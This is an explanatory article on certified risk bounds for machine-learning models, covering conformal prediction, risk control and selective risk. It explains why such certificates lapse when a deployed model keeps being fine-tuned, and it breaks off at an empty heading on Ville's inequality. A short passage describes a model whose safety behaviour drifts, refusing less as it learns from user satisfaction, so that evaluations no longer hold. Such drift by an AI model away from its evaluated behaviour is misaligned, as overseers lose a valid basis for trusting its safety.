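# Risk bounds for models that keep changing: why a certificate from a fixed calibration set can fail, and what anytime-valid methods offer instead

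## What does a certified risk bound promise?

A certified risk bound is a statistical guarantee about how often, or how badly, a machine-learning model will err on data it has not yet seen. An analyst sets aside labelled examples that were not used to train the model, measures the model's mistakes on them, and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the error rate to expect in use. The best-known method of this kind is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. These methods work with finite samples and require no assumptions about the model's inner workings or the shape of the data distribution, which makes them attractive for large neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to analyse directly. But one easily overlooked condition is that the model in use must be the one the analyst measured, and some deployed systems now change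 every few hours.

### A model that may decline to answer

A question-answering model can attach an uncertainty score to each answer, with higher scores when it is less sure. A gate releases the answer if the score is below a threshold and otherwise withholds it, perhaps handing the question to a person. Such scores can come from asking the model the same question several times. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) does this, then groups the answers that agree and ranks the groups by size. Eight matching answers out of ten indicate that the model is fairly sure.

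Suppose the operator wants an error rate of at most 10%, so the nominal level is α = 0.10. To define "error rate" exactly, the analyst first chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad a single outcome is. Here the loss is 1 when the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it withholds an answer. The risk is the expected loss on a fresh question, which here is the probability that the gate releases a wrong answer to the next question. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines this expectation over the random draw of a single test point, for a given predictor.

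The analyst also has a calibration set of n = 1,000 questions with known right answers, all kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. Exchangeability connects these questions to the next one. Random variables are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) treat exchangeability as the basic requirement of the whole approach. A stream of questions that grows harder month by month is not exchangeable, because the order carries information.

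### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest method in the family releases sets of answers. Let the model score every candidate answer to a question, and let the gate release all candidates whose score is at or below the threshold. An error now means that the right answer is missing from the released set. The procedure, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on data that exclude the calibration questions, and fix the scoring rule.
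2. For each of the 1,000 calibration questions, compute the score of the right answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10 this is ⌈900.9⌉, the 901st smallest score. It becomes the threshold.
4. For a new question, release every candidate with a score at or below the threshold.

The released set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Scoring the new question's right answer adds a 1,001st score to the list. If the 1,001 question–answer pairs are exchangeable and one fixed rule scores them all, the scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,001. It lies at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 901 or lower, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

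This argument holds even for a poor model, though the sets it produces will be large. But the new score and the calibration scores must come from the same rule, and that rule must treat the new question and the calibration questions alike. If the model had trained on the calibration questions, their right answers would tend to get lower scores than the right answer to a new question, and the ranks would no longer be uniform.

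Mouzouni reverses the procedure and asks at what level a model's most frequent answer suffices on its own. A person checks a small batch of n items, with n between 50 and 100, and the "reliability level" is the number of items where the top answer was right, divided by n + 1. Each level applies to one model on one task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had 66.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

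### A bound that holds on average

Missing the right answer is only one kind of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only fall, or stay level, as the threshold becomes stricter. The loss in the original example has this property, since a stricter gate never releases a wrong answer that a looser one withheld. The rule is to take the most permissive threshold λ for which

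n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 1,000 questions the condition becomes (wrong releases + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.10, so the analyst may loosen the gate until it lets through 99 wrong answers.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next question. Even if the gate fails on that question, the 1,001 questions together contain at most 100 wrong releases, an average just under 0.10. The analyst's threshold is therefore at least as strict as the threshold someone would choose at the same level after seeing all 1,001 questions. By exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at the full-information threshold is at most 0.10, and its expected loss at the analyst's threshold is no higher.

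This is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the next question, so an unlucky calibration set can yield a threshold whose risk is above α. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled the share of gut-polyp pixels that an image model missed, with α = 0.10 and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. These figures imply that many splits had a measured risk above 0.10, though some of the spread comes from the limited size of the test set, which had 781 images.

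### A bound that holds with high probability

An operator who will calibrate only once may want a stronger guarantee than low risk on average. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, require a threshold whose true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Here δ is the largest share of calibration sets for which the certificate may be false.

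The simplest way to get there uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded losses can fall below its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1 it gives the upper bound

R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds √(ln(20)/2,000) ≈ 0.0387 to the risk measured on the calibration set. Suppose that at some threshold the gate released 60 wrong answers on the 1,000 calibration questions. The bound is then 0.060 + 0.0387 = 0.0987, which is under 0.10, so the threshold passes. This method allows at most 61 wrong releases, while conformal risk control allows 99. The gap is due partly to the stronger guarantee and partly to the looseness of the inequality. When every loss is either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which raises the limit to about 84.

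The analyst can scan many thresholds this way without a multiple-testing correction. Because the risk can only rise as the gate loosens, the procedure goes wrong only if the bound fails near the threshold where the true risk reaches α.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score drops below a fixed threshold. On mathematical reasoning, the version with the average guarantee caught more faulty solutions than the high-probability version, which set a more cautious threshold. They suggest the high-probability version where a single violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful.

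### Errors among all questions, errors among released answers

The certificate of 0.0987 came from 60 wrong releases in 1,000 questions. That 6% estimates the marginal risk, which counts every question and treats a withheld answer as no error. The selective risk is the error rate among released answers only, so it depends on how many answers were released. The 60 errors could be among 900 released answers or among 200. With 200, the estimated selective risk is 30%, meaning 30% of the answers that users see are wrong, and the certificate is still valid. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) stresses that a bound on the marginal risk does not bound the selective risk.

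Selective risk is also harder to control, because a stricter threshold does not always lower it. If a slightly looser threshold lets through another 100 answers, all of them right, the error rate drops from 60/200 to 60/300. "Conformal Risk Control" gives no guarantee for such a loss, and it constructs cases in which the method's risk is close to the largest value the loss can take.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require monotonicity. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α, and it certifies the threshold if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. Testing many hypotheses on one data set requires a correction, and the simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Suppose the analyst tries ten thresholds with α = 10% and δ = 0.05, and one of them releases 600 calibration answers, 40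 of them wrong. If the selective risk at that threshold were 10%, the probability of 40 or fewer wrong answers would be about 0.003. This is below the cutoff of 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the threshold is certified. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold has risk at most α, so the operator may pick whichever one releases the most answers.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, recovers an average-type guarantee for selective risk that depends on stability, meaning how little the chosen threshold moves when one example is removed from the data. The error rate among released answers is at most α + 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold shifts in the sorted list of confidence scores. If K averaged 5 in the running example, the extra term would be about 0.009. K should be small for models that rank their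 own answers well.

### What the proofs hold fixed

All these methods start from a finished predictor. Bates and colleagues let the analyst fit it by any procedure on one part of the data, but it must then stay fixed while the other part sets the threshold. Conformal risk control imposes the same condition less obviously, by requiring the calibration losses and the next loss, as functions of the threshold, to be exchangeable. If the model's weights changed after calibration, the next question's loss function would come from a different model than the calibration loss functions did. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) also assumes a known, fixed family of losses. Its method uses more of the allowed risk than the original method does. On an image-classification task with a 15% target, it raised the mean risk from 14.21%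 to 14.95% and shrank the prediction sets by 17%.

The calibration data and future data must also come from the same distribution, though the training data may come from a different one. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, a change in distribution would probably come from users' prompts. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) starts from the observation that a threshold calibrated on old prompts can stop being valid when the prompts drift.

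The bound also has less visible conditions on the sample size and the number of looks at the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading count at a single n chosen beforehand. If an analyst labels another hundred questions each time the bound comes out too high, and stops at the first success, the probability of a false certificate can exceed δ because each look is another chance to pass by luck. Issuing many certificates also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If 52 weekly certificates were independent and each had a 5% chance of being wrong, that chance would be 93% over the year. The correction in Learn then Test accounts for looking at many thresholds once, but not for repeated looks over time.

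### Models that learn in use

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Online fine-tuning does this while the model is in service, often with data from its own use. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to each layer, called the adapter. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory. The model's answers and their scores depend on the original weights and the adapter together, so each adapter update creates a new predictor, to which the old threshold is still applied.

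Some models are already updated continually while in use. Cursor, an AI code editor company, trains its coding model Composer on live user interactions and describes a cycle that produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Khosravi and Huo build their work around a hypothetical hospital that updates a clinical assistant weekly with online LoRA, under a contract that caps flagged outputs at 5% of released answers. Such a contract is plausible, and it covers the model as it changes.

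Safety evaluation has mostly relied on developers training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how evaluation results expire if the model keeps learning after deployment. In one of its scenarios, users who object to a refusal usually have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models in January 2026, according to the essay, but research on it is under way. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for learning from a user's next message, and notes that the method does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones.

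### Which error rate?

For a frozen model on a stable stream, the risk is a single number. Once the model changes from round to round, at least four quantities compete for the name "error rate":

- The current risk is the expected loss of the version in use now, given everything that happened before.
- The average risk so far is the mean of the current risks of all versions up to now.
- The running error is the observed fraction of errors since the start of the stream.
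- The selective risk so far is the observed error rate among released answers.

In the hypothetical stream below, the gated model receives 100 questions per round, and the operator fine-tunes it between rounds. The first three quantities are measured in errors per question, like the marginal risk.

| Round | Current risk | Average risk so far | Answers released | Wrong among them | Running error | Selective risk so far |
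|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 80 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 75 | 9 | 0.065 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.063 | 70 | 7 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 70 | 14 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.100 | 60 | 17 | 0.102 | 0.144 |

After round 5, the average risk so far is exactly the nominal level, but the version now in service errs at almost twice that rate. The average hides this deterioration because the first four rounds were good or at least tolerable. The running error has just risen above 0.10, as much because of chance as because of the model, since 51 errors occurred where the risks predicted 50. The selective risk passed 0.10 a round earlier. A model that started badly and then improved would show the reverse pattern, with a low current risk and a running error that stays high for a long time.

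An operator who checks the released answers can compute the running error and the selective risk. The current risk and the average risk so far are properties of probability distributions, so no one can observe them directly in the stream, and a certificate for either must rely on inference.

### When does the promise hold?

Guarantees also differ in the times they cover. Khosravi and Huo sort existing methods into four groups, which in plain words are these:

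- At one fixed time. "After these 1,000 labels, the risk is at most 0.10, with 95% probability." Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test belong here. Khosravi and Huo place conformal risk control here too, although its promise is an average. For a frozen model on stable data, a certificate that is true on the first day stays true, because the risk it bounds never moves.
- At each time separately. Every week's bound has a 95% chance of being right when one considers that week alone. The chance that all of them are right may be far lower.
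- On long-run average. The error rate settles at or below 10% as the stream goes on. A stream with 300 errors in its first 1,000 answers and 9,700 in the next 99,000 ends at exactly 10%, so the promise leaves room for a very bad start. Opoku and Banahene prove that their online rule keeps this promise however it weights past prompts, which means that success on this measure cannot tell a sensible weighting from a foolish one.
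- At all times at once. With 95% probability, the bound holds in every round, so the operator can check it daily and stop at any moment. Such bounds rest on a sequential measure of evidence that rarely grows large by chance, however long one watches.

The hospital's contract requires a guarantee that holds at all times, because a cluster of errors among the first thousand answers would breach the contract regardless of the yearly average. The guarantee must also bound the error rate among the answers the hospital releases. Khosravi and Huo point to an earlier method, A-RCPS, whose guarantee holds at all times but bounds the marginal risk instead.

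## Why does the promise lapse when the model is updated?

Mouzouni found a reliability level of 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on a set of mathematics problems, but only 89.8% for GPT-4.1-nano on the same problems. Using the larger model's figure for the smaller one would be an obvious mistake. Using a model's old figure after an update is the same mistake, but it is easy to make because the updated model keeps its name and most of its weights.

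The old certificate can fail for three reasons. The update may shift the model's scores while the threshold stays the same. The developer may have used the calibration set to train the new version or to choose it. And the model's outputs may change the questions and labels that arrive. All three can happen at once, but they need different remedies.

### The scores move and the threshold stays

Suppose a gate releases every candidate answer with a score at or below a threshold, as in split conformal prediction, and the scores of right answers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of right answers with scores above any value x is then e^(−x). Ignoring sampling noise, calibration at α = 0.10 sets the threshold at ln 10 ≈ 2.30, where this share is 10%. If an update raises the mean score to 1.5, the share above the old threshold becomes e^(−2.30/1.5) ≈ 0.215. Coverage, the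 probability that the released set contains the right answer, falls from 0.90 to about 0.785, and the current risk more than doubles.

An update can break the promise without changing accuracy. If it multiplied every candidate's score by 1.5, the candidates would keep their order and the top answer to every question would stay the same. A developer who tracked only accuracy would notice nothing, although the threshold should have moved to 3.45. Scores can also shrink. If the mean fell to 0.7, the old threshold would cover about 96% of right answers, so the promise would still hold, but users would get larger sets than they need.

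Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, isolated this effect by keeping the trained model and the questions the same. They changed only the numerical precision of the running model's weights (quantization) and its temperature, which controls how sharply the model concentrates probability on its most likely answers. Lowering the temperature can cause a right answer to be withheld. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.70, and the gate releases every answer with a probability of at least 0.20, so it releases both. Halving the temperature squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.16 and 0.84, so the gate now withholds the right answer. The top answer is wrong at both temperatures, so accuracy does not change.

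Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small language models with four-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated them under each of twelve combinations of precision and temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, calibration under the matching settings gave an average coverage of 0.902. Calibration under the other eleven gave an average of 0.639, and the worst gave 0.508. The mismatched average was higher, at 0.827, on CommonsenseQA, an easier multiple-choice test. On DBpedia-14, which asks for the category of an encyclopedia entry, the averages for individual models ranged from 0.795 to 0.946, so some covered more than required. The study offers no way to predict which changes of settings will do harm. Using the largest threshold from all twelve settings restored coverage in nearly every case, but made the prediction sets larger. This works only for settings that the operator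 can list and test in advance, which excludes model versions that do not exist yet.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar collapse in coverage when language models are under pressure to conform. It attributes the collapse to shifts in the scores rather than changed answers. Calibrating under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0% and cut the rate at which the system acted on a wrong answer from 12.1% to 2.6%.

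Theory offers some reassurance about small updates. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves that the coverage lost by reusing a threshold grows at most with the square root of the two versions' training errors, measured against a common ideal model. Cutting both training errors to a quarter therefore only halves the loss that the bound allows.

### The calibration set serves twice

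Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints of a model, each with a true error rate of 0.10, and tests them all on the same 500 labelled examples. Each measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.10·0.90/500) ≈ 0.013. If the checkpoints err independently, the lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true rate, at roughly 0.066, or 33 errors in 500. The exact binomial bound for that count gives a risk of at most 0.087 with 95% confidence, so the developer would deploy this checkpoint with a false certificate, since its true error rate is 0.10.

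Successive checkpoints of one training run share many of their mistakes, so the actual bias is smaller than this but in the same direction. If the developer fixed the list of checkpoints before looking at the 500 examples, a Bonferroni correction makes the certificate valid again. Dividing δ by 100 raises the bound for 33 errors to about 0.11, which is above the contract's 10% limit.

In conformal prediction, using the calibration set to choose a model can lower coverage. Developers prefer the model with the smallest prediction sets, and a model can look best on the calibration set partly because its threshold came out too low by chance. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, discuss a worst-case bound under which choosing among 400 models on 500 calibration points could lower coverage from 0.90 to about 0.805. With the same number of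 models and calibration points, they measured coverage of 0.881 on real protein-structure data, a mild loss. In their simulations with 100 calibration points, the loss became severe as the number of models grew. Their remedy is to include the new example in the selection step, so that the choice of model treats it and the calibration examples alike. This brought coverage on the protein data to 0.899, with slightly wider intervals.

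Training a model on the calibration set does more damage than using it to choose a model. In the example with exponential scores, suppose fine-tuning on the calibration questions halves the mean score of their right answers, while the mean for new questions stays at 1. A developer who recalibrates on the same questions will then set the threshold at 1.15, which covers only 68% of the right answers to new questions. The old threshold of 2.30 would still have covered 90%.

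Bonferroni's correction requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the test results. Online development seldom has one, since each result influences what the developer tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* demonstrates the problem with random labels. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier that combined the 500 strongest by vote. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. Each attribute had only a tiny chance correlation with the holdout labels, but the analyst had selected 500 whose correlations had the same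 direction on both sets, and the vote added them up.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. It compares a model's average result on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training figure, which reveals very little about the holdout examples. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting, although with parameters below those the proof requires.

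Even a verdict of "approved" or "rejected" reveals something about the test data. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), the developer learns only this verdict on each proposed update. Since the next proposal can depend on the verdict, a plan for T updates branches into 2^T − 1 possible models, and a plain Bonferroni correction must cover all of them. For 52 weekly updates, that is about 4.5 quadrillion models. With 1,000 labels, the term that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the measured risk would rise from 0.039 to 0.14, which is more than the whole 10% allowance. Feng and colleagues reduce the correction in two ways. After an approval, they pass that test's share of the permitted error probability to later tests, and they account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, this approved many more beneficial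 updates than earlier methods did and still controlled the rate of bad approvals.

Fresh test data would remove the problem of reuse, but a series of updates can still make a model worse if each one is compared only with the last approved version. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Each new drug is nearly as good as the last one approved, but after several approvals the current drug is clearly worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They accepted an update if it was better on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and at most five percentage points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on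 one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching the two measures each time.

When each proposed update had to pass a test only against the last approved version, sensitivity and specificity fell from about 0.79 to 0.72, even though new monitoring data kept arriving. When each had to pass against every version approved so far, both stayed near 0.78. Testing against only the original model also avoided the decline in this simulation. It did poorly in another simulation, where the proposals first improved and then fluctuated. Performance there ended at 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the stricter policies. Once the current model is much better than the original, an update can be much worse than the current model and still pass a test against the original.

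### The model's outputs change the data

A deployed model can also change the population it serves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use the example of a bank that automatically approves applicants whose estimated probability of serious delinquency is low enough and sends the others to human reviewers. In the simulation, applicants can respond by lowering their estimate by 0.3 whenever this gets them below the approval threshold, but this doesn't change whether they will repay.

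A simplified version shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose the original estimates are correct and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bar is at 0.4. Then 0.4²/2, or 8%, of all applicants get automatic approval and later fall behind on payments. Once applicants react, everyone with an original estimate of up to 0.7 gets through, and the share rises to 0.7²/2, or 24.5%. Calibration data from before the rule took effect would have supported a certificate at 10%. Users of a question-answering service could do something similar by rephrasing a question until the gate releases an answer.

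Li and colleagues define the performative risk of a threshold λ as

R(λ) = E[ℓ(y, T_λ(x))], with (x, y) drawn from D(λ),

where T_λ is the decision rule with threshold λ, ℓ is the loss, and D(λ) is the distribution of cases that results from using that threshold. Ordinary calibration estimates the loss of a new threshold on data that arrived under an old one. Their procedure begins with a threshold so strict that it approves nobody automatically. It then loosens the threshold in steps, collects new data after each step, and adds a safety margin in proportion to the size of the next one. The margin has to be at least as large as the population's actual sensitivity to the threshold, which the bank does not know and must estimate from experience. In the credit simulation the method kept the risk below its limit of 0.30. The scoring model itself stayed fixed throughout.

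A model's outputs can also distort the labels. Suppose a gate releases 80% of answers, and 5% of the released answers and 40% of the withheld ones are wrong. If the operator learns about errors only from users, who see only released answers, every new label comes from the easier part of the stream. An operator who used these labels to certify the model without its gate would estimate an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 0.8·0.05 + 0.2·0.40 = 12%. The problem can be harder in medicine. In their work on bio-creep, Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for early cancer whose results would probably change what patients and doctors do next, so the true diagnosis may not be measurable at all.

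Freezing the model would not prevent any of this, and a frozen clinical model loses accuracy over time as treatments, patients and measurement procedures change. But a model refitted on accumulating data is not guaranteed to outperform the original, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. They blended the two models and adjusted the blend as outcomes came in. In predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease on records of 108,002 hospital admissions, the blend had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.904 for the frozen model. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the disease above one who does not.) Their theory limits how much worse the updated predictions can be than the original model's, on average over the whole period. This helps protect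 against bad updates, but it does not limit the error rate itself.

### Five language models, eight sequences of tasks

The largest direct measurement of stale thresholds in fine-tuned language models comes from *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, April 2026). Shihab and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters (two Pythia models, two Llama-3 models and Mistral 7B) on each of eight sequences of tasks. Seven sequences consisted of classification or multiple-choice questions, including general language tests, law, medicine and news topics. The eighth moved from general questions to writing code. Each task had 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

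Shihab and colleagues scored each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and set the nominal coverage at 0.90. After each round of training, they measured accuracy and the coverage that the old thresholds gave. In the most striking case, coverage on Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started. The released sets missed the right answer 39% of the time, almost four times the nominal 10%, and a standard accuracy check would have shown little sign of the problem.

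A single round of training can be enough to make the promise lapse. After Shihab and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), average coverage over the six tasks in that sequence dropped from 0.90 to 0.67. Coverage fell most on MNLI, from 0.87 to 0.34, although that task has nothing to do with film reviews. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points, but this is weak evidence that its abilities were intact. Accuracy before any fine-tuning was 0.30, about what guessing among three labels would achieve, so it had little room to fall. The Llama-3 result is more convincing on this point.

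Coverage on MNLI did not stay low. With the threshold unchanged since before the first update, coverage after later rounds was 0.70, 0.67, 0.97, 0.80 and finally 1.00, the last probably because the prediction sets contained nearly every label. An operator who checked coverage only at the end would have concluded that the threshold was safe.

Over the seven classification sequences, coverage fell by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4. Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, with a median of 3.1. The figure depends somewhat on the method of averaging, since dividing the mean coverage loss by the mean accuracy loss gives 3.8. Llama-3 8B, the largest model, also lost the most coverage on average, 24.6 points. They favour the explanation that larger models produce sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights shifts the scores a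 lot without changing the top answer.

To test this explanation, the study compared coverage loss with two possible predictors for every task and training round in the Pythia-1.4B sequence. The change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance in coverage loss, and the shift in the score distribution explained 89%. The study measured this shift by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The 89% is high partly by definition, because the coverage lost at a fixed threshold is the gap between the same two curves at one point and so can't exceed the largest gap. The study's theoretical drift bound relies on the same relation. In the exponential example, the largest gap is 0.148 and the coverage loss is 0.115. The 18% is therefore the more informative figure. It means that accuracy, which developers usually monitor, is a poor warning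 signal for coverage.

Methods that protect accuracy did not help coverage much either. Shihab and colleagues tried ten continual-learning techniques, which usually aim to stop a model from forgetting old tasks. They used Llama-3 8B and a sequence of tasks that mixed law, difficulty levels and news topics. Without these techniques, the model lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. The best technique mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data. It cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

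### Refitting the threshold

If the stale threshold is at fault, a new threshold should repair coverage without any change to the model. Shihab and colleagues set aside 200 labelled examples per task and never trained on them. After each update they scored these examples again with the new model and recalculated the threshold for each task. They call this calibration replay, and compared it with several alternatives on the same model and sequence:

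| Recalibration after each update | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None: keep the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Rescale each task's probabilities (temperature scaling) | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks' examples together | 5.6 |
| A threshold per task, from 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A threshold per task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

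The weights were the same in every row, so the fall from 33.1 to 1.8 shows that the stale threshold was at fault. It does not prove that the updated model is as good as the old one, because refitting restores coverage for any model, however poor, by enlarging the sets if necessary. An operator should therefore also check the size of the sets or the number of answers the gate withholds.

The shared threshold falls short on some tasks because it gives the intended coverage only over the mixture of tasks. If two tasks are equally common and their right answers have exponential scores with means 1 and 1.5, the threshold that covers 90% of the mixture is about 2.90. It covers 94.5% of right answers on the first task and 85.5% on the second, harder task. An average over all users would not show the shortfall on the harder task.

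Refitting each task's threshold reduced the average loss over the seven classification sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. On the mixed sequence, refitting with 50 examples per task left a loss of 4.8 points, while 1,000 examples left 0.6. These remaining losses are about as large as calibration noise would produce. With 200 examples, a new threshold's true coverage has a standard deviation of about two points across draws of the examples, even if nothing else is wrong.

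### How far the experiments carry

The effect was smaller in some settings. On Pythia-410M, the smallest model, coverage fell 17 points and accuracy fell 7 over a sequence of news topics, a ratio of 2.4. Shihab and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the model's flatter probabilities and the similarity of the topics. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. If sharper probabilities increase the effect, larger models could do worse, but a trend across five models is weak evidence for that.

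The training schedule also differs from most online fine-tuning. The models moved abruptly from one data set to another, training for three passes over 10,000 examples each time. The hospital assistant with weekly updates would get similar questions each week, so its scores would probably drift more slowly. Small shifts can still accumulate when nobody recalibrates, and the experiments do not show how fast. They also do not settle what happens when a model writes free text. In the coding sequence, Shihab and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem and counted a problem as covered if at least one program they kept passed its tests. Llama-3 8B's coverage fell by 25 points, and recalibration reduced the loss to 2, but the proof does not extend to this case.

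For classification, the proof behind calibration replay applies the ranking argument for split conformal prediction to each new model. It requires labelled examples that represent the current task and scores from the new model, since scores logged under the old model would reintroduce the earlier error. The new model must also not depend on the calibration examples in any way. A developer who rejects an update because it did badly on the 200 examples is using them to select a model, which reintroduces the bias described in the best-of-100 example.

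The guarantee also applies to each version separately, on average over possible draws of the calibration examples. With 200 examples, about one draw in six produces a threshold whose true coverage is below 88%. A developer who releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, releases about 1,750 versions a year. If the same 200 examples are used to calibrate them all, one unlucky draw can leave coverage too low for many versions in a row.

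## What makes a bound anytime-valid?

Repeated checking can make a certificate fail even when the model doesn't change. Suppose the gate is frozen and its risk stays constant. Every week the operator labels another 100 answers and computes a 95% confidence interval for the risk from all the labels so far. An anytime-valid method limits the chance that any of these intervals misses the true risk to 5%, however often the operator checks.

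### The cost of looking again

A 95% interval misses the true risk when the observed error rate is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. At the second look, half of the labels are new, so the standardized errors at the first two looks have a correlation of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that at least one of the two intervals misses is 8.3%. This probability rises to 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and over 50% after 1,000.

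With more looks, this probability rises toward 100%. Looks after 100 labels, 10,000 labels, a million labels and so on each use 100 times as much data as the one before, so their errors are almost independent. Each has a 5% chance of missing, so with enough of them, at least one miss is practically certain.

Peter Armitage and colleagues described this inflation in 1969, but it is still common in practice. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give the example of companies that monitor website experiments continuously with methods designed for a single look. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that testing a model's calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. This is right if each test uses only that day's data, since the chance of 365 tests without a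 false alarm is then below one in 100 million. If each test uses all the data so far, the chance of a false alarm within the year is a little under a half.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with a stronger guarantee than ordinary intervals have:

- Ordinary intervals: for every n, P(risk is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Confidence sequence: P(risk is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

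The key difference, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes, is that an anytime-valid bound has "for every n" inside the probability. Howard and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to coverage at whatever moment the analyst stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

### Ville's inequality

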